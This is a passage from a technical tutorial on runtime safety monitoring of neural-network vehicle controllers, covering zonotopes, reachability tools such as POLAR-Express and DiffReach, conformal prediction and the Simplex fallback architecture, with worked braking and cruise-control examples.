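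Splitting the box helps if the monitor passes the pieces through a nonlinear model or a network before the check, or if it can discard pieces that contradict the readings. It doesn't help if the only calculation is a single linear check, because the smallest margin occurs at a corner of the box, and that corner is still in one of the pieces.

In their partitioning paper, Harapanahalli and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting on a simple system with a position and a speed, controlled by a small network. They bounded the set of possible states five steps ahead with two methods: their adaptive one, which splits a piece only when its bounds are about to become too wide, and an older one that splits the starting box evenly.

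| Method | Time (s) | Area of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Even splitting, 4 pieces | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Even splitting, 16 pieces | 3.15 | 0.010 |
| Adaptive splitting, coarse setting | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive splitting, fine setting | 0.83 | 0.0075 |

Using four times as many pieces reduced the area by a factor of 15, but the calculation also took 15 times as long. At its fine setting, the adaptive method gave an even smaller area in about a quarter of that time. It saves time partly by reusing a large piece's network bounds for the smaller pieces inside it.

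The number of pieces rises quickly with the number of state components. Halving every component once gives 4 pieces for this system, 16 for a vehicle with four components and 64 for the cruise-control state. Harapanahalli and colleagues also tested a four-component vehicle model, with up to two rounds of splitting, which gives up to 256 pieces. Predicting 1.25 s of motion took between 1.2 and 4.3 s, which is too slow for a monitor that must repeat the calculation every 0.25 s. A graphics card can shorten the calculation by processing the pieces in parallel, as in Shen and Chou's test.

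### Using other set shapes

In the radar example, a reading of 39 m proves that the car is safe, but the smallest axis-aligned box around $K$ allows gaps from 37 to 41 m. The lead car can be between 48 and 50 m and the ego car between 9 and 11 m, as long as the gap between them matches the reading. An axis-aligned box cannot express that condition, so this computing problem comes from the shape of the set.

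The simplest solution is to store the gap as a state component in place of one of the positions. A more general one is to use a zonotope, which is a set of the form

$$c + \beta_1 s_1 + \dots + \beta_m s_m, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $s_i$ are called generators. A box is the special case in which every generator points along a coordinate axis. For a lead position of 49 ± 1 m and an ego position of 10 ± 1 m, the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each changes the gap by up to 1 m, so the gap is 39 ± 2 m. Adding a generator (1, 1) moves both cars together and doesn't change the gap. If the positions share their 1 m uncertainty and the gap has its own uncertainty of 0.5 m, the generators (1, 1) and (0.5, 0) describe both facts, and the gap is 39 ± 0.5 m.

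Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix only requires multiplying its centre and generators, and the result is exact. A rotated zonotope is therefore still a zonotope, whereas an algorithm that uses boxes has to enclose a rotated box in a larger one, as *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) points out. With zonotopes, the bounds are also sound without the sign condition on the observer's gain, so the observer can use changes in the lead car's speed to estimate its acceleration.

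But each new uncertainty adds generators to the zonotope. In the cruise-control example, four sensor errors and the lead car's command would add five per control period, or 50 per second. To limit this growth, the algorithm must regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. It can enclose some generators in an axis-aligned box (boxing) or stretch the generators it keeps until they cover the ones it removes (absorption), but both methods widen the zonotope.

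Whether boxing or absorbing a surplus generator is better depends on the vehicle's next step. Suppose the vehicle's model turns the generator (1, 1) by 45°. The generator then lies along one axis and adds 1.41 to the half-width of only that component. If the algorithm boxes the generator before the turn, it adds 1.41 to both components. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) calculate this extra width for every surplus generator and use it to choose between boxing and absorption. They tested the method in eleven nonlinear scenarios. It usually gave tighter sets than the best of four standard methods and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse in the ROBE and JET benchmarks, where its predictions of the next step were inaccurate.

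Zonotopes are convex, so they can't fit every shape tightly. If a car drives 20 m in a straight line with a heading uncertain by 0.3 radians (17°) either way, its possible final positions form an arc. Any convex set containing the arc also contains the straight line between its ends, whose midpoint is 0.9 m from the nearest possible position. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* illustrates the same problem with a parabola and avoids the excess by covering the curve with many small boxes. The number of boxes rose from 213 to 46,421 as the tolerance fell from 0.3 to 0.02.

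A star set generalises further by also allowing linear constraints on the coefficients $\beta_i$. If the model is linear, a star set can represent the effect of each reading exactly, because a reading with bounded noise is a pair of linear constraints. However, a containment check then requires a linear program instead of a simple sum. In 2023, Harapanahalli and colleagues considered both the closely related constrained zonotopes and the verification tool POLAR too computationally demanding for use at runtime. A year later, Yang and colleagues ran POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express, every 0.2 s for a robot with three state components, so the judgement no longer holds for small systems.

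### Using the reading to shrink the box

A monitor that keeps a box can still use a contractor to remove parts of it that are inconsistent with a reading. *Asymptotically minimal contractors based on the centered form* (2023) defines a contractor as a function that shrinks a box without losing any point that satisfies a given constraint. A contractor is minimal if it returns the smallest possible box.

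The radar reading of 37.3 m means the gap is at most 37.8 m. Because the ego car is at 11 m or less, the lead car must be at 48.8 m or less, and because the lead car is at 48 m or more, the ego car must be at 10.2 m or more. The new box allows gaps from 37 to 38.6 m, compared with 37 to 41 m before. This range still includes gaps that meet the 38 m requirement, so the box can't prove a violation. Checking the radar interval directly, before converting it into positions, does prove the violation, because its upper bound of 37.8 m is below 38 m.

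### Unsafe points that may be spurious

A solver may find an unsafe state in the box that the vehicle cannot be in, which is called a spurious counterexample. For $x(1-x)$ on [0, 1], interval arithmetic allows the value 1, but this would require $x$ to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. In the cruise-control example, the box contains a state with the lead car at 48 m and the ego car at 11 m, but a radar reading of 39 ± 0.5 m rules out the resulting 37 m gap.

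To check whether an unsafe point is spurious, the monitor must search for a complete run that leads to it. The run's initial state, disturbances and noise values must lie within their assumed bounds, and the run must reproduce all the readings. If no such run exists, the point is not in $K$. This doesn't certify the vehicle as safe, because other unsafe points may still be consistent with the readings. If a run does exist, the unsafe state is possible, but the vehicle may be in a different state that also fits the readings.

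In offline verification, a genuine counterexample refutes the claim that every allowed run is safe. At runtime, the problem is to determine which of those runs the vehicle is actually following.

For a linear model with known commands, the monitor can use a linear program to find the minimum margin over all consistent runs, instead of testing points one by one. If the minimum is at least zero, the state is certified. If the maximum is negative, a violation is certain. If the minimum is negative and the maximum is not, the available information is insufficient to decide, and the monitor can stop refining its bounds.

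In the cruise-control simulation, a program covering the last 100 periods would have about 106 unknowns, six for the initial state and one per period for the lead car's command. The four sensors would add about 800 constraints. The small drag term is nonlinear, but the monitor can replace it with an interval. Using only recent readings keeps the program small, and it is sound if the starting box for those periods is sound, because leaving out older readings can only enlarge the set of consistent runs.

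### Getting more information

When $K$ itself contains both safe and unsafe states, the monitor needs more data. Often the next reading is enough. Suppose the radar reads 38.2 m, so the gap is between 37.7 and 38.7 m. A tenth of a second later it reads 38.8 m, so the gap is now at least 38.3 m. With the speed unchanged, the required gap is still 38 m, and the monitor can certify the new state. If the relative speed is at most 0.1 m/s in either direction, the gap has changed by no more than 0.01 m, so it was at least 38.29 m at the first reading and the earlier state was safe too.

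Waiting doesn't always work. If the true gap is a constant 38.3 m and the radar always reads 0.4 m too low, every reading gives the same interval, from 37.4 to 38.4 m. Averaging many readings doesn't help, because the monitor's only assumption is that the error is at most 0.5 m, which doesn't guarantee that errors cancel out. The gap may also shrink during the wait.

A more accurate sensor reduces the range of gaps where this happens. At exactly 20 m/s, with a radar error of up to 0.5 m, a monitor that uses the radar interval always passes a car with a gap of at least 39 m. For a gap between 38 and 39 m, the result depends on the error in the reading. Halving the maximum error halves this range.

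In the cruise-control example, the controller aims for exactly the required gap, and it might be easier to change that target. If it aimed for one metre more, radar error alone would no longer cause failed checks while the car held that target. The car would follow slightly further behind, but the monitor would be much more useful.

### How likely a failed check is to mean danger

While its assumptions hold, a sound monitor certifies no unsafe state, so all unsafe states are among the failed checks, along with some safe ones. Let $p$ be the share of checks in which the vehicle is unsafe, and $f$ the share of safe states that the monitor doesn't certify. The probability that the vehicle is unsafe, given a failed check, is

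$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{not certified}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor performs a million checks and the vehicle is unsafe in 1,000 of them ($p = 0.001$), all of which fail. If 5% of the checks on a safe vehicle also fail ($f = 0.05$), that adds 49,950 failures, so only about 2% of failed checks indicate an unsafe state. If better bounds reduce $f$ to 0.001, only 999 checks fail on a safe vehicle, and that share rises to about 50%.

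Tighter bounds therefore make failed checks less frequent and more informative. If the bounds are so wide that the monitor never certifies anything, then $f = 1$ and a failed check provides no information, so the formula gives $p$, the probability without a monitor.

These figures count provable violations as inconclusive checks. If the monitor can prove half of the 1,000 violations, 500 unsafe states remain among the inconclusive checks. With $f = 0.05$, the probability that the state is unsafe after an inconclusive check falls from 2% to about 1%.

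An engineer would have to estimate $p$ and $f$ from driving that resembles the vehicle's actual use. A controller that keeps only the required gap will have a much higher $f$ than one that stays well back. Failed checks also tend to come in groups. If a car follows near the limit for ten seconds, 100 checks in a row may fail for the same reason, and these are much weaker evidence of danger than 100 independent failures.

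## Safe sets the vehicle can stay in, and prediction

A vehicle can satisfy its safety rule and still be unable to avoid a collision. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, such as the end of a traffic queue. The spacing rule requires 38 m at this speed, so the car passes the check with 12 m to spare. But if it can slow down by at most 3 m/s², its stopping distance is

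$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 3} \approx 66.7\text{ m},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the deceleration. The car will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it brakes at once. If it keeps its speed, the check goes on passing for another 0.6 s and first fails about 38 m from the obstacle.

Uncertainty about the speed makes the requirement stricter. If the speed is known only to be at most 21 m/s, the monitor has to allow for 73.5 m.

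The spacing rule assumes that the vehicle in front is moving and needs some distance to stop. For a stationary obstacle, it guarantees enough room only at ego speeds up to about 13 m/s. It can also fail behind a moving car. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, with the 52 m gap that the rule requires. If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 66.7 m, which leaves the ego car 118.7 m to stop. At the same deceleration, the ego car needs 150 m.

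An engineer can fix this by restricting the safe set to states from which the vehicle can still avoid a collision, or by having the monitor predict the vehicle's future states and check those too.

### Safe sets with a way out

For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, the car can stop in time if

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0.$$

Under full braking, $d$ falls at the rate $v$. The stopping distance falls at the same rate, because its derivative is $(v/b)\times(-b) = -v$, so $h$ stays constant until the car stops. If $h$ is non-negative when braking starts, the car stops in front of the obstacle. The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore form an invariant set under full braking. The monitor checks a state interval against this set using the smallest distance and the highest speed in the interval.

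The car also needs time to start braking. If the next check comes 0.1 s later and the network can accelerate by up to 2 m/s² until then, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 70.0 m to stop. It covers 2.0 m before the check and 68.0 m while braking from 20.2 m/s.

The actuator lag matters more. With the cruise-control model's half-second lag, and ignoring drag, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 76.3 m to stop after a full-braking command if its acceleration is zero, and about 79.7 m if it is accelerating at 1 m/s². The safe set must therefore account for the ego car's acceleration, which the sensors in that example don't measure.

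*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) adopts the passive safety property of Maček and colleagues, which requires that no collision can occur while the vehicle is moving. A stationary car therefore counts as safe. Other drivers can still run into it, so on a motorway an engineer may prefer a fallback controller that pulls onto the hard shoulder.

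For lane keeping, the fallback steers the car back to the centreline. Let $y$ be the distance from the centreline in metres and $s$ the sideways speed in m/s, and suppose the fallback produces $\dot s = -y - 2s$. Consider the function

$$V = (s+y)^2 + 2y^2, \qquad \dot V = -2\,(y^2+s^2).$$

$V$ never increases, so a car that starts with $V \le 2$ keeps $V \le 2$. This implies $2y^2 \le 2$, so the car never strays more than 1 m from the centreline. If the lane has 1 m of room on each side, the states with $V \le 2$ form a safe set, and the fallback can keep the car in it. $V$ keeps falling until the car is back on the centreline.

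Control engineers call such a $V$ a Lyapunov function. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller eventually brings the vehicle to its target. The set $V\le 2$ is convex, so the monitor only needs to check the corners of the state interval. If $y$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 m and $s$ is between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s, the largest value of $V$ at a corner is 0.81, which is below 2, so the check passes.

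A barrier function is a function like $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set and that some controller can keep from becoming negative. Engineers can also train neural networks to represent barrier and Lyapunov functions. According to *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, if the vehicle's equations are known, a verifier can prove that the learned function has the required properties, and a check against it is then sound. If the equations are unknown, little work exists on making such functions reliable. For this case, the paper proposes watching the running system for violations and using them to repair the neural controller and the learned function. This can remove errors that have shown up, but it can't prove that none remain.

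Where no formula is available, an engineer can compute the set backwards, starting with acceptable final states, here a stationary car short of the obstacle. The next step adds every state that one second of full braking brings into the set, and this step is repeated. A car at 3 m/s stops within 1.5 m. A car at 6 m/s covers 4.5 m in the first second and slows to 3 m/s, so it needs 6 m in total. Further rounds give stopping distances of 13.5, 24, 37.5, 54 and 73.5 m for speeds of 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 m/s, which match $v^2/(2b)$.

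The result is a backward reachable set. If there are disturbances, a state is added only if every admissible disturbance leads back into the set. For example, if a wet road reduces the deceleration to between 2.5 and 3 m/s², the engineer has to assume 2.5 m/s², and a car at 20 m/s needs 80 m to stop. A grid with 100 values for each of the six cruise-control components would have a trillion points, so engineers do this calculation before the drive and often use a simpler model.

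Sometimes the network itself keeps the vehicle inside an invariant set. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents VerSAILLE, which reuses results from control theory in unbounded-time proofs like the one for highway driving mentioned earlier. If such a proof succeeds, the monitor doesn't need to predict anything while the state interval lies inside the invariant set.

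### Approximating the set from inside

The exact set of recoverable states, $R$, is rarely available, so the monitor uses an approximation, $S$. Certifying the true state $x$ as recoverable requires

$$x \in X \subseteq S \subseteq R,$$

where $X$ is the state interval. The observer may make $X$ too large, but the engineer must not make $S$ too large. An error in the wrong direction at either point invalidates the certificate.

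For example, suppose an engineer replaces the stopping-distance curve $v^2/6$ with a straight line to get a linear constraint. The tangent at 20 m/s lies below the curve. At 25 m/s it gives 100 m, but the car needs 104.2 m, so the monitor would certify a car at 102 m that can't stop in time. The chord between 15 and 25 m/s lies above the curve in that range. It gives 70.8 m at 20 m/s, about 4 m more than necessary, but with it the monitor would never certify a car in this speed range that can't stop in time.

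The lane-keeping set also leaves out some recoverable states. A car 0.8 m from the centreline and drifting outwards at 0.3 m/s has $V = 2.49$, so the check fails. Solving the equations shows that the car would get no further than 0.84 m from the centreline before the fallback brought it back.

If the state interval and $S$ do not overlap, the vehicle is certainly outside $S$, but it may still be in $R$. To prove that a collision is unavoidable, the monitor would need a second set that contains all of $R$.

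$R$ also depends on the manoeuvres available. The car 50 m from the obstacle can't stop in time, but at constant speed it takes 2.5 s to reach it. Moving 2 m sideways in that time requires a sideways acceleration of only 0.64 m/s². If the next lane is free, a fallback that can steer may avoid a collision that braking alone can't.

### How far ahead to look

The interval observer already predicts one control period ahead. This is enough if every state in the safe set is recoverable, because the fallback can still take over at the end of the period.

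Without a safe set that the vehicle can stay in, the monitor needs a longer prediction horizon. At a constant 20 m/s, the car covers its 66.7 m stopping distance in 3.3 s. With a shorter horizon, the predicted set may not touch the obstacle until it is too late to stop. Actuator lag raises the minimum horizon to 3.8 s. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues predicted 1.0 s ahead for a model racing car, based on how long it took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

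The monitor also has to assume something about future commands, and this determines what a passed check proves.

| Commands assumed in the prediction | What a passed check proves |
|---|---|
| The present command, held constant | No collision within the horizon if the command doesn't change |
| The network's commands, bounded using its weights | No collision within the horizon under the network |
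| The fallback's commands until the vehicle stops | The fallback can still stop the vehicle safely |
| Any command the actuators allow | No collision within the horizon under any controller |

The last assumption is the simplest, but its predictions widen quickly, to about 50 m after 5 s in the cruise-control example. Predicting the fallback leaves nothing unchecked after the horizon, because the vehicle is stationary by then.

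If the obstacles move, the monitor also has to predict their motion and compare the vehicle's set with theirs at the same moments, because a car can safely pass through a place that another car has just left.

### Face-lifting

Bak, Johnson and co-workers developed a prediction algorithm for small on-board computers, which Musau and colleagues extended to obstacles. It encloses the reachable set in a sequence of boxes, each covering a short time step. In simplified form, one step of length $\tau$ works like this:

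1. Choose a trial box somewhat larger than the present one.
2. Compute how fast each state component can change anywhere in the trial box.
3. Move each face of the present box by its largest outward rate multiplied by $\tau$.
4. If the enlarged box fits inside the trial box, accept it. If not, choose a larger trial box or a shorter step.

The last test makes the result sound. As long as the vehicle's state is inside the trial box, its rates of change stay within the computed limits. At those rates, the state can't reach the edge of the box within the step, so the limits hold for the whole step. The boxes also cover the motion between the start and end of each step, so the algorithm can't miss a narrow obstacle that the vehicle passes mid-step.

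The step length determines how tight the result is. Take a car that starts at exactly 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 s. It travels 34 m. The algorithm treats the speed as an interval during each step, which gives these bounds:

| Step length | Number of steps | Distance travelled after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1 | 28 to 40 m |
| 1 s | 2 | 31 to 37 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 32.5 to 35.5 m |

All three results are sound, and halving the step halves the width. If an obstacle is 36 m ahead, the first two checks are inconclusive and the third proves that the car won't reach it within 2 s. But at 2 s the car will be 2 m from the obstacle and still travelling at 14 m/s, so the crash is unavoidable.

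Musau and colleagues' version starts with a step of one tenth of the horizon and halves it in each round. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program stops when it estimates that another round wouldn't fit into the remaining time. They gave the program 25 ms of each 50 ms control period, in which it completed an average of 6.1 to 8.7 rounds on their one-tenth-scale car's computer.

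The program checks each box against the obstacles as soon as the box is computed. If a box touches an obstacle, the contact may come only from the over-approximation, so the program abandons the round and starts again with half the step length. It stops halving when the step becomes too short for reliable arithmetic. It reports that the vehicle is safe only if it finishes a round without contact.

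Musau and colleagues assume that the current command stays constant throughout the horizon. The program therefore doesn't need the network's weights, so it can monitor a camera-based network with 1.6 million parameters. Bounding that network's later commands would require modeling the images its camera will record, and Musau and colleagues don't see a clear way to produce those images.

They describe the assumption as conservative, because close to a wall the prediction may show a collision that the network would steer away from. The prediction can also miss a collision. If the car is driving safely past an obstacle, a prediction with the present command shows no collision, but the network may turn towards the obstacle in the next period. The prediction is sound for the model with a constant command, but in the real loop it is sound only until the next command.

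The next check will include the new command, but by then the car may no longer be able to avoid the obstacle. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their car can enter such a state, because they have no proof for the fallback controller or the switching rule.

### Taylor models and POLAR-Express

Predicting the network's own behaviour is harder because each command depends on the state at that time. Suppose the network holds a car near 20 m/s by changing its speed $v$ each second by $-0.5\,(v-20)$. If the speed starts between 19 and 21 m/s, the change is between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. Adding the two intervals gives 18.5 to 21.5 m/s, which is too wide because it includes cases where the network speeds up a car that is already too fast. Repeating the addition each second gives an interval about 15 m/s wide after five seconds.

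A Taylor model avoids this by expressing every quantity as a polynomial in the initial uncertainties, plus an interval for the remaining error. Here the initial speed is $20 + q$, with $q$ between −1 and 1. The change is $-0.5q$, which keeps the information that a faster car gets a stronger correction. The next speed is therefore $20 + 0.5q$, which lies between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. After five seconds, the interval is only 0.06 m/s wide.

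Yang, Zhan and colleagues, in *POLAR-Express*, describe a tool that applies this idea to the whole control loop. For each control period, it goes through the following steps:

1. Enclose the sensor readings that the present set of states could produce, and convert them to network inputs.
2. Carry the enclosure through the network, layer by layer, to get a set of possible commands.
3. Solve the vehicle's equations for one period with any command in that set, and store the states along the way.
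4. Use the set at the end of the period to start the next one.

The tool can easily apply the network's weights and biases to a polynomial, but it has to approximate ReLU, which is not a polynomial. For an input range that includes zero, it uses a Bernstein polynomial $p$, a weighted average of ReLU's values at evenly spaced points. ReLU is convex, so $p$ never lies below it. The gap is largest at zero, where ReLU is 0 and $p(0) = \varepsilon$. ReLU therefore lies between $p-\varepsilon$ and $p$.

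For inputs from −1 to 1, the second-order polynomial is $p(z) = (z+1)^2/4$, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The tool stores this as the polynomial $p(z) - 0.125$ with an error interval of ±0.125. A first-order polynomial would give an enclosure 0.5 wide, and a fourth-order one 0.19 wide, so going from second to fourth order narrows the enclosure less than going from first to second.

The tool solves the vehicle's equations with Flow*, a program that also builds Taylor models for motion in continuous time. Shen and Chou explain that this method guesses an error interval, substitutes it into the equations and checks that the resulting error lies within the guess. Face-lifting also guesses and checks, but with boxes. For the braking car in the table above, a Taylor model gives exactly 34 m in a single step because the position is a polynomial in time.

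The bounds are sound for a given vehicle model and set of initial states, but a tool can be too slow to compute them in a moving vehicle. In a worked example by Yang and colleagues, with polynomials of fourth and sixth order and a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the tool took 11 s to predict 35 control periods.

### The Turtlebot study

In 2024, Yang and colleagues simulated a TurtleBot 3, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s. A neural network steered it through a left turn. A rotating laser scanner with a range of about 3.6 m located obstacles of random size and position, which the network had no information about.

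Every 0.2 s, POLAR-Express computed the set of positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps under the network's control. If this set touched an obstacle, an obstacle-avoidance controller took over until the network's predicted set was clear. With second-order polynomials, the robot got past single and multiple obstacles. Ten-step predictions stayed within the 0.2 s limit on average with Taylor polynomials of up to third order. The order of the Bernstein polynomials had little effect on computing time.

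The study then compared four horizons. The total times for 10, 20 and 30 steps are calculated here from the other two columns.

| Steps ahead | Time under the avoidance controller | Share of total time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.97 s | 26.97% | 77.8 s |
| 15 | 22.37 s | 27.94% | 80.05 s |
| 20 | 25.19 s | 30.6% | 82.3 s |
| 30 | 28.99 s | 32.46% | 89.3 s |

With a 30-step prediction, the robot took 15% longer to finish than with a ten-step one. A 15-step prediction took 0.26 s to compute, so only the shortest of the four horizons met the 0.2 s limit. A late result also covers less of the future, because part of the predicted time has passed by the time the monitor can use it.

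Accumulated over-approximation may explain some of the extra time under the avoidance controller, but the study doesn't measure how much. Comparing the predicted sets with many simulated runs would show how much of the extra width reflects states the vehicle can actually reach.

The guarantee also doesn't cover sensor error or disturbances, which the study leaves to future work. Each prediction starts from a single estimated state, but an interval observer could supply a box of initial states instead. The avoidance controller has no safety proof either. This matters little for a robot moving at 0.22 m/s, which would stop within 2.5 cm if it could brake at 1 m/s², so the study provides little evidence about fast vehicles with long stopping distances.

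### Parallel prediction on graphics processors

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, speeds up Taylor models by simplifying their polynomials. General polynomials vary in size, so they run poorly on graphics processors. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and some time-dependent terms, and adds the rest to the error interval. It bounds the network with CROWN and keeps the result in linear form, as described earlier.

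In a test that used a neural network with random, untrained weights as the vehicle model, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all time steps jointly, and its sets were slightly larger. For the equations of a quadrotor drone, a method based on simple intervals was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of its predicted sets grew until the numbers overflowed.

The tool also handled a group of six linked drones with 72 state components. It predicted 2 s of flight in 0.20 s, compared with 0.14 s for a single drone. Its predicted position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The true ranges lie between the two, because simulated runs can miss the extremes.

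A ten-jointed robot arm was more difficult. The computed horizontal range of its tip was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in the simulated runs. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the computed width to 0.74 but increased the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 s.

Predicting over long horizons remains a problem. When Shen and Chou made the prediction for a drone under neural control five times as long, 42% of the runs produced sets of infinite volume. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this share to 24%. A set of infinite volume is still sound, but a monitor can't use it to certify anything.

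Shen and Chou's bounds are sound for the model they use. If that model is a neural network trained on recorded motion, the bounds don't guarantee anything about the real vehicle. Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin for the model's error, for example by conformal prediction, a statistical method described below. The guarantee for the real vehicle would then be statistical, even though the calculation within the model accounts for its own errors exactly.

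### Learned and statistical predictors

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reachable-set calculation with a trained network. The network takes the centre and half-width of the interval for each of six state components and two commands, and outputs the state interval one step later. Applying it repeatedly gives a prediction over several steps. The training examples come from a conventional algorithm based on star sets. The star-set representation can involve around 100,000 numbers, while the network's intervals need a few dozen at most.

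The method then checks each vehicle's state against linear limits and tests whether the areas the vehicles could occupy overlap. It assumes other drivers may choose any command in a preset range. For the ego car, it assumes later commands stay within a preset distance of the current one, a limit the car would have to enforce.

These bounds are empirical, because Fan and colleagues judge the network by comparing its output with that of the conventional algorithm. Even if the two agree closely on test cases, the network could still produce an interval that is slightly too narrow in another case, and the error would carry into later steps, as each step starts from the previous result. A proven limit on the network's error would solve this, since the monitor could widen every interval by that amount. The method checks only separate moments. A car at 30 m/s covers 3 m in 0.1 s, so a sound monitor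 would also have to account for the motion between those moments.

Neural predictive monitoring uses a network to predict whether the vehicle can reach an unsafe state within the horizon, instead of computing a reachable set. To train the network, engineers take many states and determine offline whether the vehicle can reach an unsafe state from each of them within that horizon. During driving, the monitor only has to run the network once per check. Fan and colleagues object that such classifiers, including one by Phan and colleagues from 2019, solve only part of the problem because they don't provide the reachable set itself.

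Conformal prediction can limit how often a classifier misses a dangerous state. Suppose the classifier gives each state a danger score, and the engineers have 999 known dangerous states that they did not use in training. They set the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest score among these states. If a new dangerous state comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

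The calibration has to use dangerous states separately from safe ones. If only one state in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 99.9% of the time but fails to detect any of the dangerous ones.

Even with correct calibration, the 1% miss rate is an average over all dangerous states, and the rate may be much higher for an unusual kind, such as an obstacle on a sharp bend. The guarantee also depends on the new states resembling the calibration data, so it no longer applies if the car moves from dry roads to icy ones. Repeated checks as a car approaches an obstacle help less than independent checks would, because the successive states are similar and a network that misses the first may well miss the next ten.

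Statistical methods can also produce whole reachable sets, and Shen and Chou name GoTube as an example. Such predictions can provide early warnings alongside a sound check. But if the monitor skips the sound check based on these predictions, the combined guarantee is only statistical, because the sound check might not run when the prediction misses a danger.

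## Acting on a failed check

When a check fails, the throttle, brakes and steering still need a command for the next control period. A cautious design treats every state that the monitor can't certify as if it were unsafe. Most failed checks may occur while the vehicle is safe (about 98% did in the earlier hypothetical example), but the monitor can't distinguish these from the rest. A guarantee for the whole drive holds only if the vehicle responds to every failed check.

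In that example, the vehicle would respond needlessly about 50 times for every real danger. Slowing slightly 50 times is acceptable if it avoids a collision, but making 50 emergency stops on a motorway is not, because each one could cause a rear-end crash.

The network also loses driving time quickly as the bounds widen. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, using a simulated racing car with a camera-based network and a simpler controller that took over after failed checks. With exact vehicle-model parameters, the network drove 80% of the time. Its share fell to 63% with 20% uncertainty in the parameters and to 45% with 30% uncertainty. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network drove less than 2% of the time at 45% uncertainty.

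### From an alert to a full stop

The mildest response is an alert, which leaves the command unchanged and relies on a human to act. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react travels 30 m before responding, so the alert must come while the car still has at least 30 m to spare. In a driverless car, an alert has no immediate effect, but engineers can use the log to find where the bounds are too wide.

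The next step is to slow down or widen the gap. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 38.5 m, where the required gap is 38 m. If the monitor's estimate of the margin is accurate to within 1 m, the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5 m and the check is inconclusive. Slowing to 19.5 m/s, which the passengers would hardly notice, reduces the required gap to 37.3 m. With the gap still at 38.5 m, the margin then lies between 0.2 and 2.2 m and the check passes.

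A stronger response is to change the network's command, for example by reducing an acceleration from 1 to 0.5 m/s². A still stronger one is to replace the network temporarily with a fallback controller. The last resort is to stop the vehicle, which keeps it from driving into anything but may leave it standing in traffic.

A mild response is acceptable only while a stronger one is still certain to work. An engineer can ensure this with two checks. If the car fails the spacing check but its state interval lies well inside the set of recoverable states, easing off is enough. If the next command could take the car out of the recoverable set, the monitor must override it immediately. The less room the car has to recover, the stronger the response must be. For example, a car that is definitely 1 m too close to a lead car travelling at the same speed needs a gentler response than a car whose check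 against a stationary obstacle is inconclusive.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard arrangement for switching between controllers. It combines a main controller without a safety guarantee (here the neural network), a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while a system was running.

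Let $S$ be a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves under the fallback controller, and let $X(t)$ be the present state interval. Each control period then runs as follows:

1. The observer updates $X(t)$ with the latest sensor reading.
2. The network computes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state interval one period ahead under that command, $X(t+1)$.
4. If $X(t+1) \subseteq S$, the command goes to the actuators.
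5. If not, the fallback controller's command goes to the actuators instead.

The drive must begin with $X(0)\subseteq S$. The true state then stays in $S$ whichever controller is active, because any command that passes step 4 leads to a state in $S$. If a command fails, it never reaches the actuators, and the fallback takes over from the present state, which is still in $S$. The monitor has to switch while it can still certify that the fallback works from every state in the interval.

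Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle with brakes that deliver exactly 3 m/s² without delay. The distance is between 70 and 71 m and the speed is between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. The car needs at most 67.3 m to stop, so the fallback has at least 2.7 m to spare. The network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². After 0.1 s, the distance could be as short as 67.98 m and the speed as high as 20.2 m/s, at which the car needs 68.01 m to stop. The predicted worst case is about 2 cm outside the safe set, so the fallback brakes now. If the monitor let the command through and waited for the next check, the car might no longer be able to stop in time.

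While the fallback is driving, the computed interval may grow beyond $S$. This doesn't endanger the vehicle, since the true state is still in $S$, but it delays the return of control to the network. The proof that $S$ is invariant must also account for errors in the fallback's measurements. Full braking needs no measurements, but a fallback that steers back to the centreline uses the car's position in the lane. If that position is known only to within 0.1 m, $S$ must be invariant despite that error.

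The argument above allows the network to resume control as soon as a command passes step 4. The vehicle might then switch between two controllers several times a second, and Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth can make a system unstable. Designers therefore add a stricter condition for returning control to the network, such as a minimum number of consecutive passed checks.

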